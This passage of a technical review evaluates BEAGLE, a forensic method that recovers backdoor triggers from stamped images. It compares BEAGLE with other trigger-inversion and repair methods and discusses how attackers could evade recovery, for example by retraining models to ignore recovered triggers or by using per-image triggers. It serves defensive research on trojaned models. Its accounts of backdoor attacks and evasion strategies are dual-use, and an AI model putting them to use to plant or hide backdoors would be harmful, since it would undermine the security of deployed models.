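| Trigger, ASR | – | 92% | 100% | – | 24% | 97% |

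There are ten tests with patches and nine with blends. (Averaging the individual results doesn't quite reproduce the published figures. For BEAGLE's trigger it gives an SSIM of 0.86 over all 30 tests instead of 0.83. The ranking stays the same.)

Against patches, Februus restored the right label in 70% of pictures and the triggers it extracted worked on 92%, compared with its overall averages of 38% and 45%. For the yellow square and the varying patch alone, it restored the label in 97%. BEAGLE's advantage is with blends. A translucent trigger leaves part of the source visible at every pixel, so ten pictures and a good estimate of the mask can recover a lot. Cutting out one region can't remove a trigger that covers the whole image. In the remaining 11 tests, which used warps, filters and similar attacks, BEAGLE's restored images were on average slightly less similar to the originals than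 the stamped images were.

BEAGLE did best on small images. On 32 by 32 pixel traffic signs with the watermark, it raised the image's PSNR from 18.8 to 37.9 decibels, a typical error of 3 levels out of 255, and the trigger's SSIM rounded to 1.00. On 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images, the restored image had a lower SSIM than the stamped one in all five tests. With the yellow-square attack, SSIM fell from 0.95 to 0.75, although PSNR rose from 22.7 to 26.9 decibels. PSNR depends heavily on the few pixels with large errors. Those were under the patch, and BEAGLE improved them. SSIM averages over the whole image, and the GAN had probably lost fine detail everywhere else.

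Cheng and colleagues also tried the composite attack, in which the trigger is an ordinary object covering a large part of the picture. The recovered trigger had an SSIM of 0.97 and worked on 94% of clean images, but the restored images had an SSIM of only 0.63, as one would expect with an opaque trigger.

### What 100% accuracy and 96% ASR measure

The model labelled every restored picture correctly, but the search had used the correct labels to minimise the model's error on those same ten pictures. The perfect score shows that the search met this objective. Wahida and colleagues got a perfect score in much the same way, by adding noise to stamped faces until a classifier gave the true label. BEAGLE's GAN makes that kind of shortcut harder but can't rule it out.

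The investigator has to supply the victim label anyway, so the restored image is useful for its pixels rather than its label, and SSIM and PSNR are the scores to judge it by.

The 96% ASR is better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues measured it on images that the search hadn't used. But it shows only that the triggers work, and Neural Cleanse's triggers worked too.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to an independent check. They trojaned two models with the same trigger, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other, with a different architecture, on German traffic signs. They recovered the trigger from one model and tried it on the other, in both directions, for ten attacks. Almost all the recovered triggers had a high ASR on the model they didn't come from. The true trigger, or something near it, should work on both models, but a pattern that exploited a quirk of the first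 model would be unlikely to work on the second.

### Where Februus's trigger scores better

Februus did beat BEAGLE on the appearance of some patch triggers. For the yellow-square attack:

| Pictures | SSIM, no trigger | SSIM, Februus | SSIM, BEAGLE | ASR, Februus | ASR, BEAGLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 63% | 100% |
| Faces | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 95% | 100% |
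| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |

On the faces, BEAGLE's trigger also had almost three times the average pixel error of Februus's. The PSNR of BEAGLE's trigger was 19.9 decibels, slightly worse than the 20.9 decibels for no trigger.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the mask. Februus removes a whole region, so its mask is exactly zero outside that region. BEAGLE adjusts a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1, and some of the values outside the patch end up slightly above zero. If the mask is 0.02 at a pixel where the trigger pattern differs from the photograph by 100 levels, stamping changes that pixel by 2 levels. Nobody would see one such change, but thousands of them lower the scores. Inside the patch, a mask slightly below 1 lets some of the photograph show through.

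The explanation fits the ImageNet result, where Februus's trigger scored 0.97 for similarity but failed on 37% of pictures, while BEAGLE's worked every time. In the one example that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, Februus's trigger captured only part of the patch. To get a clean outline, an investigator could try setting small mask values to zero and checking whether the trigger still works. Cheng and colleagues don't report doing this.

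### Fewer images

In another set of tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the number of stamped and clean images:

| Stamped images | Clean images | Patch: image SSIM | Patch: trigger SSIM | Patch: ASR | Reflection: image SSIM | Reflection: trigger SSIM | Reflection: ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 99% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 97% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 96% |
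| 10 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 85% |

The patch columns contain the paper's clearest evidence that a recovered trigger shouldn't be judged by its ASR alone. With 10 clean images instead of 100, the trigger still worked every time, but its SSIM fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and its PSNR from 28.2 to 16.6 decibels. Both scores are below those of pictures with no trigger, which score 0.95 and 22.8 decibels in the main tests.

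Cheng and colleagues conclude that the number of images has a minor impact. This holds for the ASR of patches and reflections, but the number of images does affect what the trigger looks like, and for the warping attack the ASR also fell, from 90% to 28%. They suggest that a small set of images gives a poor estimate of the means and standard deviations used in normalisation. Stray marks may also survive more easily when the search checks the trigger on only ten images.

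For a patch, the number of stamped images mattered less than the number of clean ones. Cutting the stamped images from ten to two lowered the trigger's SSIM by 0.04, while halving the clean images lowered it by 0.08. An opaque patch shows its own pixels in every stamped image, so a second image already rules out most wrong outlines. For the reflection, two stamped images were enough to recover a working trigger but not a good source, because they reveal very little about how much contrast the blending has removed. The restored images had an SSIM of 0.58, against 0.53 for untouched ones in the main tests, and their PSNR was slightly worse than that of untouched images.

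Some of the ten images may not be stamped, because a user might also send in images that the model misclassified for ordinary reasons. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing one, three or five of the ten with such images. Even with five replaced, the recovered triggers had an ASR of around 90%. They attribute this to ordinary mistakes having no feature in common, so that they pull the search in different directions. They give no similarity scores for this test, so it is unclear whether the recovered triggers still looked like the real ones.

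### Normalisation, the loss weight and the GAN

Turning off normalisation did the most harm with reflections. The restored image's SSIM fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and its PSNR from 21.1 to 12.0 decibels, while the trigger's SSIM fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Results for the random pattern also worsened, but by less. With the faint stripes, normalisation slightly lowered the restored image's SSIM, from 0.86 to 0.84, but raised the ASR from 86% to 94%. Cheng and colleagues report no such test for patches.

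The weight α sets the balance between getting the pixels right and getting the labels right. For reflections on CIFAR-10:

| α | Image SSIM | Image accuracy | Trigger SSIM | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 70% | 0.32 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.85 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.88 | 82% |

With a weight of 0.1, the search is close to trigger inversion and finds a pattern that works on nearly every picture but looks nothing like the reflection. With a weight of 100,000, it reproduces the stamped images and the model's behavior counts for less, so the trigger looks slightly better but works less often. Oddly, accuracy fell to 70% at the lowest weight, where the labels count most, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain why.

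An investigator may not have a GAN trained on the right kind of picture. To test this case, Cheng and colleagues used a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, to separate reflection triggers from pictures of traffic signs and faces. SSIM for the restored image was 0.81 on CIFAR-10, 0.58 on the signs and 0.42 on the faces. For the trigger it was 0.89, 0.76 and 0.63, in the same order. The model still labelled every restored picture correctly, and the recovered triggers still worked on at least 96% of clean images.

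The researchers' main results cast doubt on their explanation that the wrong GAN caused the drop on traffic signs. In the main tests, reflections on traffic signs scored 0.59 for the image and 0.77 for the trigger, almost the same as with the CIFAR-10 GAN. Either the mismatch did almost no harm, or the GAN in the main tests suited traffic signs no better. On faces, however, the wrong GAN lowered the image score by 0.20 and the trigger score by 0.09, from 0.62 and 0.72 in the main tests. At 0.42, the restored faces were no more similar to the originals than the stamped ones, at 0.43. This is the clearest example of a perfect accuracy score on a picture that BEAGLE had hardly restored.

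### Building scanners from recovered triggers

Cheng and colleagues wanted the decompositions mainly to detect other trojaned models. They had in mind the way security analysts study one captured piece of malware to recognise related malware.

Pasting a recovered trigger onto pictures and feeding them to another suspect model doesn't work well, because each attacker picks a different patch. On a set of 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, where the triggers were patches that worked on every class, this classified 60% of the models correctly. BEAGLE instead extracts what the triggers have in common:

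1. Decompose stamped images from several trojaned models.
2. Describe each recovered trigger by a few numbers. For an opaque patch these are the position of its centre, its size (the sum of the mask) and its pixel values.
3. Group similar triggers with a standard clustering method.
4. Fit a bell curve to each number within a group.
5. Run ordinary trigger inversion on the suspect model, with a penalty for any trigger whose numbers fall outside the middle 70% or so of those curves.

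For the patches in the TrojAI competition, BEAGLE decomposed triggers from 20 models and found an average size of 1,317 pixels, with a standard deviation of 284. The resulting penalty on mask size is zero between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels, and 100 times the distance from the average outside that range. Unlike the penalty in Neural Cleanse, it discourages masks that are too small as well as too large.

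On the same 40 models, the scanner built this way was 98% accurate. On the larger set of second-round models, adding the penalties to Neural Cleanse cut its false alarms from 85 to 21. It also detected fewer trojaned models, 76 instead of 85, but its overall accuracy rose from 86% to 94%.

The gain is much smaller over scanners that experts had already tuned by hand for the competition, between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points for two of them, K-Arm and ABS (a method that looks for neurons a trojan has compromised). Here BEAGLE automates the tuning, using a few captured attacks instead of the organisers' announcements about what the triggers would look like. But the captured attacks must be of the right kind, since a scanner built from patches detected none of 20 models trojaned with warps.

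### Unlearning the backdoor

A recovered trigger can also help repair the model it came from. Cheng and colleagues stamped recovered triggers onto training pictures, kept the true labels and retrained the model briefly, so that it learned to ignore the trigger. They assumed that the investigator had 1% of the original training data. The results are averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy on clean pictures | ASR |
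| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| Retraining on clean pictures only | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 87.6% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 88.1% | 12.7% |
| Retraining with BEAGLE's triggers | 88.1% | 4.8% |

Neural Attention Distillation and Adversarial Neuron Pruning are established repair methods that don't need a trigger. BEAGLE helped most on the attacks they handled poorly. On the watermark attack, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.8%, compared with 14.2% for distillation and 41.2% for pruning. Retraining on clean images barely weakened the reflection attack, leaving an ASR of 94.4%, while BEAGLE lowered it to 13.6%. All four repairs worked on the random pattern, and retraining on clean images alone lowered the ASR to 0.5%.

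Cheng and colleagues treat this success as further evidence that their triggers closely match the real ones. It's weak evidence, because a trigger that looks quite different from the real one can serve the same purpose, as Wang and colleagues found when they retrained a face recognition model with a Neural Cleanse trigger.

### Work since BEAGLE

No paper from 2024 to 2026 appears to extend the joint search or to repeat Cheng and colleagues' tests with newer attacks, larger images, or a diffusion model in place of the GAN. The scores above therefore all come from one team.

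*Kill it with FIRE* (2026), the most closely related recent work, also compares stamped pictures with clean ones, but it compares their features inside the network. It averages a layer's features over the clean pictures, does the same for the stamped ones, and takes the difference. The features of the individual photographs largely cancel, as the photographs did in the watermark work of Dekel and colleagues, leaving the shift that the trigger causes. The stamped and clean pictures don't have to be versions of the same photographs. The method can instead compare each stamped picture with a deliberately corrupted copy of itself, since corruption tends to damage the trigger's features more than those of real objects. The result is a direction in the network's features that can counteract the trojan while the model runs. This direction contains no pixels, so it doesn't give the investigator a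 source picture or a patch.

An investigator who can reproduce the trigger can use a more direct method from *Kill it with FIRE*, stamping the trigger onto clean images and comparing each image before and after. Stamping a trigger recovered by BEAGLE could produce those pairs.

Kaneko's theorem about reconstructing an attacker's secret rule also concerns an investigator with many stamped examples, but it requires as many as the attacker used. Cheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of their 48,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 4,800. BEAGLE can work with ten stamped images because, instead of learning the rule from scratch, it assumes that the attacker used the patch formula, or something close to one of its other models of stamping, and that the source was an ordinary picture of a known class.

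## Triggers and attackers that break the assumptions

BEAGLE's search relies on the assumptions that each stamped pixel is a blend of source and trigger, that all ten pictures carry the same trigger, that the model has only one backdoor, and that the attacker hasn't planned for someone to separate the pictures into source and trigger. Attackers can break any of these assumptions, sometimes unintentionally.

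### Why no mask describes a warp

Suppose a warp shifts part of a picture by half a pixel, so each stamped pixel there is the average of the source pixel and its left neighbour. Two photographs both have a brightness of 0.40 at one of these pixels, but the neighbour is 0.20 in one and 0.80 in the other. The stamped values are 0.30 and 0.60. With a fixed mask and trigger, the patch formula always turns the same source value at that pixel into the same stamped value, so it can't fit both pictures. *WaNet* (2021), the paper behind the best-known warping attack, notes that earlier attacks added independent content to a picture, while a warp only manipulates existing pixels.

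Some colour filters fit the formula. A filter that fades a picture, x' = 0.8·x + 0.1, has the same effect as a grey trigger with a mask of 0.2. But a filter that strengthens contrast, x' = 1.2·x − 0.1, doesn't fit, because it would need a mask of −0.2. A filter that calculates the new red value partly from the old green one doesn't fit either, because the formula treats each colour separately.

These changes can be impossible to undo, even for someone who knows exactly what they were. If the source has one-pixel-wide stripes alternating between 0.20 and 0.80, the half-pixel warp turns them into a uniform 0.50. A filter that pushes bright pixels past white erases the differences between them.

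### A small grid at every pixel

For such triggers, Cheng and colleagues replace the patch formula with one that calculates each stamped pixel from the 3 by 3 block of source pixels around it. For each colour channel, at position (i, j):

x'(i, j) = Σ w_pq(i, j)·x(i + p, j + q) + b(i, j), with p and q running from −1 to 1

The nine weights w and the bias b can differ at every pixel, and the search adjusts them all. In an example from the BEAGLE paper, the central source pixel is 3, and each cell below shows a source value multiplied by its weight:

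| Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 0.2 | 1 × 0.5 | 8 × 0.1 |
| 2 × 0.5 | 3 × 0.9 | 16 × 0.0 |
| 4 × 0.1 | 0 × 0.7 | 7 × 0.2 |

With a bias of zero, the products add up to 7.8, which is the new value of the central pixel.

The half-pixel warp has weights of 0.5 each for the centre and its left neighbour. The contrast filter has a central weight of 1.2 and a bias of −0.1 at every pixel. The patch formula is also a special case, with a central weight of 1 − m and a bias of m·t. The grid cannot represent a warp that moves content further than one pixel.

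This flexibility makes the grid hard to determine. Each colour value has ten unknowns, and ten stamped images give ten equations. Even if the investigator guessed all ten sources wrongly, some set of grids would usually turn those guesses into exactly the right stamped images. BEAGLE therefore penalises differences between the grids of nearby pixels, and still requires the trigger to work on the 100 clean images.

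Many different transformations can meet those requirements. Cheng and colleagues built a scanner for WaNet from this formula and ran it on clean CIFAR-10 models, where it found transformations with an average attack success rate of 80%, compared with 94% on the trojaned models. The scanner they started from averaged 20% on the clean models. They attribute the increase to the grid being expressive enough to produce adversarial perturbations.

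### Restoring warped and filtered pictures

For these triggers, BEAGLE normalises the stamped image and uses the GAN to redraw the result instead of unstamping it, since the grid has no simple inverse. This step doesn't use the estimated trigger, which can influence the source only through the loss. Improving the trigger therefore helps the source less directly than it does with a patch.

Normalisation alone removes much of a filter's effect because, like the filter, it stretches and shifts pixel values. For the Gotham filter on CIFAR-10, the restored images had an SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the stamped images. Without normalisation, the restored images had an SSIM of 0.81.

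On ImageNet, restoring the warped WaNet images made them less like their originals than the stamped versions had been. SSIM with the originals fell from 0.98 to 0.67, and PSNR fell from 38.7 to 25.0 decibels. The recovered trigger worked on 91% of clean images, but its average pixel error was more than six times the error from applying no trigger.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor restoration to normalisation, which can shift pixel values slightly, and to the change being so small. Their CIFAR-10 results support this: turning normalisation off raised the PSNR of the restored WaNet images from 26.2 to 29.3 decibels, while the trigger's ASR fell by only one percentage point. However, the investigator can't turn it off for every picture, because filters and reflections need it.

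### Choosing the form by attack success rate

The grid supplies two of the four forms that BEAGLE chooses between, a simple transformation for filters and a complex one for warps. The choice depends on how often each form's trigger works on clean images:

| Attack | Opaque patch | Constant blend | Simple transformation | Complex transformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99% | 87% | 42% | 82% |
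| Reflection | 76% | 96% | 71% | 74% |
| Instagram filter | 52% | 85% | 98% | 68% |
| WaNet | 84% | 78% | 74% | 97% |

The correct form always had the highest success rate, by at least 12 percentage points, but the wrong forms also did well. An investigator who tried only patches on the WaNet model would find one that worked on 84% of images and might wrongly report that the attacker had used a patch. The complex transformation could in principle copy the BadNets patch exactly, so it probably reached only 82% because the smoothness penalty discourages sharp edges.

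The comparison can show which of the four forms works best, but not whether any of them is right. For example, the fit was poor for DFST, an attack that uses a GAN to add visual effects to the whole picture. On traffic signs, the effect BEAGLE recovered had a larger average pixel error than no effect.

### Applying the patch formula in another space

In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues keep the patch formula but first change how they represent the picture:

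x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the pixels into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts them back. For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the pixels unchanged.

Suppose a filter turns every picture sepia by keeping each pixel's brightness and replacing its colour with the same brown. No fixed mask describes this filter in red, green and blue values. If φ converts each pixel into one number for brightness and two for colour, the mask is 0 for brightness and 1 for colour. The formula then shows that the original colours cannot be recovered, just like the pixels under an opaque patch.

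The investigator doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to stand in for φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and the trigger. Four constraints limit the search:

- Converting a picture and converting it back must return nearly the same picture.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted picture. (The sepia filter would need a more compact space than brightness and colour.)
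- The stamped picture must have an SSIM of at least 0.85 with the clean one.
- The features that the trigger activates inside the model must produce the target class even in combination with the remaining features of other pictures.

The last constraint matters a great deal. In one set of tests, dropping it cut the average ASR from 94% to 65%.

Like other inversion methods, UNICORN uses no stamped images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, its triggers had these success rates on images the search hadn't used:

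| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| WaNet | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels | 55.8% | 99.3% |

UNICORN was also much better than Neural Cleanse at telling trojaned models from clean ones when the trigger was a filter or a warp. On sets of 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, UNICORN was 97.5% accurate for filters and 92.5% for warps, compared with 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse. Both methods were 95% accurate for attacks that mix pixels.

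Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted triggers may differ from the injected ones, because a model also responds to similar triggers. For the yellow patch, the search found the right corner and colour. Their numerical comparison of the two triggers uses the features each one produces inside the model, so it doesn't measure how closely the pixels match.

In principle, an investigator with stamped images could combine this formula with BEAGLE's search. Where the mask is below 1, unstamping would become x = φ⁻¹((φ(x') − m·t)/(1 − m)). This would provide an inverse for warps and filters, which the 3 by 3 grid lacks. But the two networks would add many more unknowns, and ten pictures might not be enough to determine them.

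### Triggers that change with each picture

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* trains a generator to make a trigger for each picture, and uses a test during training to keep that trigger from working on other pictures.

If each image has its own trigger and mask, having several stamped images loses most of its benefit. Ten images then leave forty more unknowns than equations at each pixel, compared with four when the trigger and mask are shared. Averaging the images no longer brings out the trigger, and the transfer test fails. BEAGLE's loss would penalize the correct answer, because one of its terms requires the recovered trigger to make the model assign other clean images to the target class. Cheng and colleagues didn't test BEAGLE on such an attack. The stamped images still share a generator, so the investigator would have to recover the function that turns images into triggers.

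Methods that process one image at a time don't need a shared trigger, but these triggers are difficult for them too. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison on CIFAR-10, TRIM left the lowest attack success rate, at 16.34%. FLARE left 21.60%, ZIP 31.40% and ShrinkPad 47.30%.

VSSC is an attack whose triggers have a recognisable meaning, such as an object in the scene. TRIM cut its ASR on ImageNet pictures from 91.61% to 5.13%, while the other three defences left it at 35% or more. It probably helps that the trigger has an outline, because TRIM hides one outlined object at a time.

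An investigator who only wants a safe model may be better off repairing it than studying the images. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments with 16 repair methods and eight attacks. Most of the methods worked better against triggers that depend on the image, such as those in input-aware attacks and WaNet, than against fixed triggers. None of the methods used stamped images.

### Triggers that only change position

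A patch that changes position from picture to picture is a much smaller problem, since its pixels stay the same. Each picture adds only two unknowns, the patch's horizontal and vertical position, instead of a new trigger. An investigator can line up the copies, as Dekel and colleagues did with watermarks. Cheng and colleagues also show a decomposition of two street scenes with the patch in different places.

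The Dynamic attack varies the patch itself, but the trigger BEAGLE recovered still worked on every test image, so the model must have been responding to something that stays the same across images. Using ten stamped images instead of two raised the recovered patch's SSIM only from 0.77 to 0.78, which is below the 0.95 for leaving the patch off.

### Several backdoors in one model

Cheng and colleagues trained models with three backdoors (a BadNets patch, an Instagram filter and a WaNet warp) to test what happens when the stamped images don't all exploit the same one. If the three have different target classes, the investigator can sort the images by predicted label and analyse each group separately.

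The harder case is when all three triggers lead to the same class. The researchers gave BEAGLE ten pictures, four with the patch, three with the filter and three with the warp. The best patch it found had an average ASR of 91.7%, and the best transformation had 87.3%. A scanner built from such results correctly classified ten trojaned models and ten clean ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model with several backdoors is easier to detect.

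That may be true for detection, but they report no similarity scores, and a single patch can't correctly decompose all ten pictures. The 91.7% could come almost entirely from the BadNets backdoor. An investigator could try to sort the pictures by removing the recovered patch from each one and running the edited picture through the model again. Those that still get the target label probably carry something else.

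Backdoors in the same model can also interfere with one another. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tested ten types of trigger in combination and reports that they can coexist, overwrite one another or activate one another's backdoors. If one trigger can activate another's backdoor, an investigator can't tell from a high ASR which of them they have recovered.

### Adversarial examples among the evidence

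An attacker could also contaminate the evidence with adversarial examples aimed at the target class. Cheng and colleagues first gave BEAGLE a clean model and ten adversarial examples. The best trigger BEAGLE found worked on 69.7% of the clean images. Their scanner flagged none of the ten clean models they tested, which they attribute to adversarial examples not sharing a universal trigger.

They then mixed adversarial examples with real stamped images. These are the success rates of the recovered triggers:

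| Adversarial examples among the ten pictures | BadNets | Reflection | WaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 92.5% | 80.9% |

The search still finds a working trigger when half the images are false positives. But it also found a trigger that worked on 69.7% of images in a model with no backdoor, so an investigator can't treat a success rate of about two-thirds as proof of a backdoor.

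### Models trained to ignore the recovered trigger

The most direct countermeasure is for the attacker to run BEAGLE first. Cheng and colleagues simulated this by recovering the trigger from a trojaned model, stamping it on clean pictures with their correct labels, and adding these to the training data. The model should then respond to the real trigger but not to BEAGLE's version of it. They ran BEAGLE again on the retrained models:

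| Attack | Real trigger's ASR, before | Real trigger's ASR, after | Recovered trigger's ASR, before | Recovered trigger's ASR, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Reflection | 99% | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| SIG | 95% | 57% | 94% | 21% |
| WaNet | 99% | 64% | 90% | 61% |
| Gotham filter | 100% | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| DFST | 100% | 100% | 92% | 77% |

For the four attacks not shown, neither figure fell by more than about three points.

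Cheng and colleagues conclude that the countermeasure either leaves BEAGLE working or spoils the attack. They argue that the recovered triggers are so similar to the real ones that training the model to ignore the recovered triggers also weakens the real ones. This fits the reflection and WaNet results, where the two rates fell to similar levels.

It fits SIG, the faint stripes, less well. The real trigger still worked on 57% of pictures, which is far from harmless, while the recovered one worked on only 21%. And for DFST, the recovered trigger lost 15 points while the real one lost none, so the attacker gained some protection.

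SIG is also a rare case of a recovered trigger that looks right but doesn't work. After retraining, the recovered stripes had an SSIM of 0.93, down only slightly from 0.96. A model can apparently learn to treat two very similar patterns differently, so neither high similarity nor a high ASR guarantees the other. An investigator who dismissed the stripes because of their 21% ASR would have discarded an accurate image of the trigger.

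The recovered WaNet warp had an ASR of 61%, lower than the 69.7% that BEAGLE reached on a clean model, so no ASR threshold could accept the real backdoor and reject the false one.

The experiment also covers only one round of recovering a trigger and training the model to ignore it. An attacker could repeat the process, recovering a new trigger each time. Whether the attack would still work after several rounds is unknown.

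*Isolate Trigger* (2025) considers attackers who plan ahead by hiding the trigger among features of the source image. An imprecise search then tends to return those features and miss the real trigger. The paper argues for recovering triggers precisely, even though imprecise ones are often good enough for repair. When the target class is known, retraining with random images in place of the trigger is enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. Part of the success of any repair, including one that uses BEAGLE's triggers, may therefore come from the retraining itself. Disabling the original trigger also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since Abad and colleagues could still make models output the target class afterwards.

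### Scanners built for another kind of trigger

The scanners that BEAGLE builds from captured attacks carry the same assumptions over to new models. Cheng and colleagues tried three of them on 20 models trojaned with WaNet and 20 clean ones:

| Scanner built from | WaNet models detected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Filters | 2 of 20 | 53% |
| WaNet warps | 18 of 20 | 93% |

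On warps, the patch scanner did no better than labelling every model clean. This is expected because the penalties BEAGLE uses to keep the search close to known patches also steer it away from warps. Filters and warps both use the 3 by 3 grid, but that didn't help the filter scanner much.

Scanners transfer better between similar triggers. When the researchers left one of five Instagram filters out of the captured attacks, accuracy on models with all five fell only from 93% to 87%.
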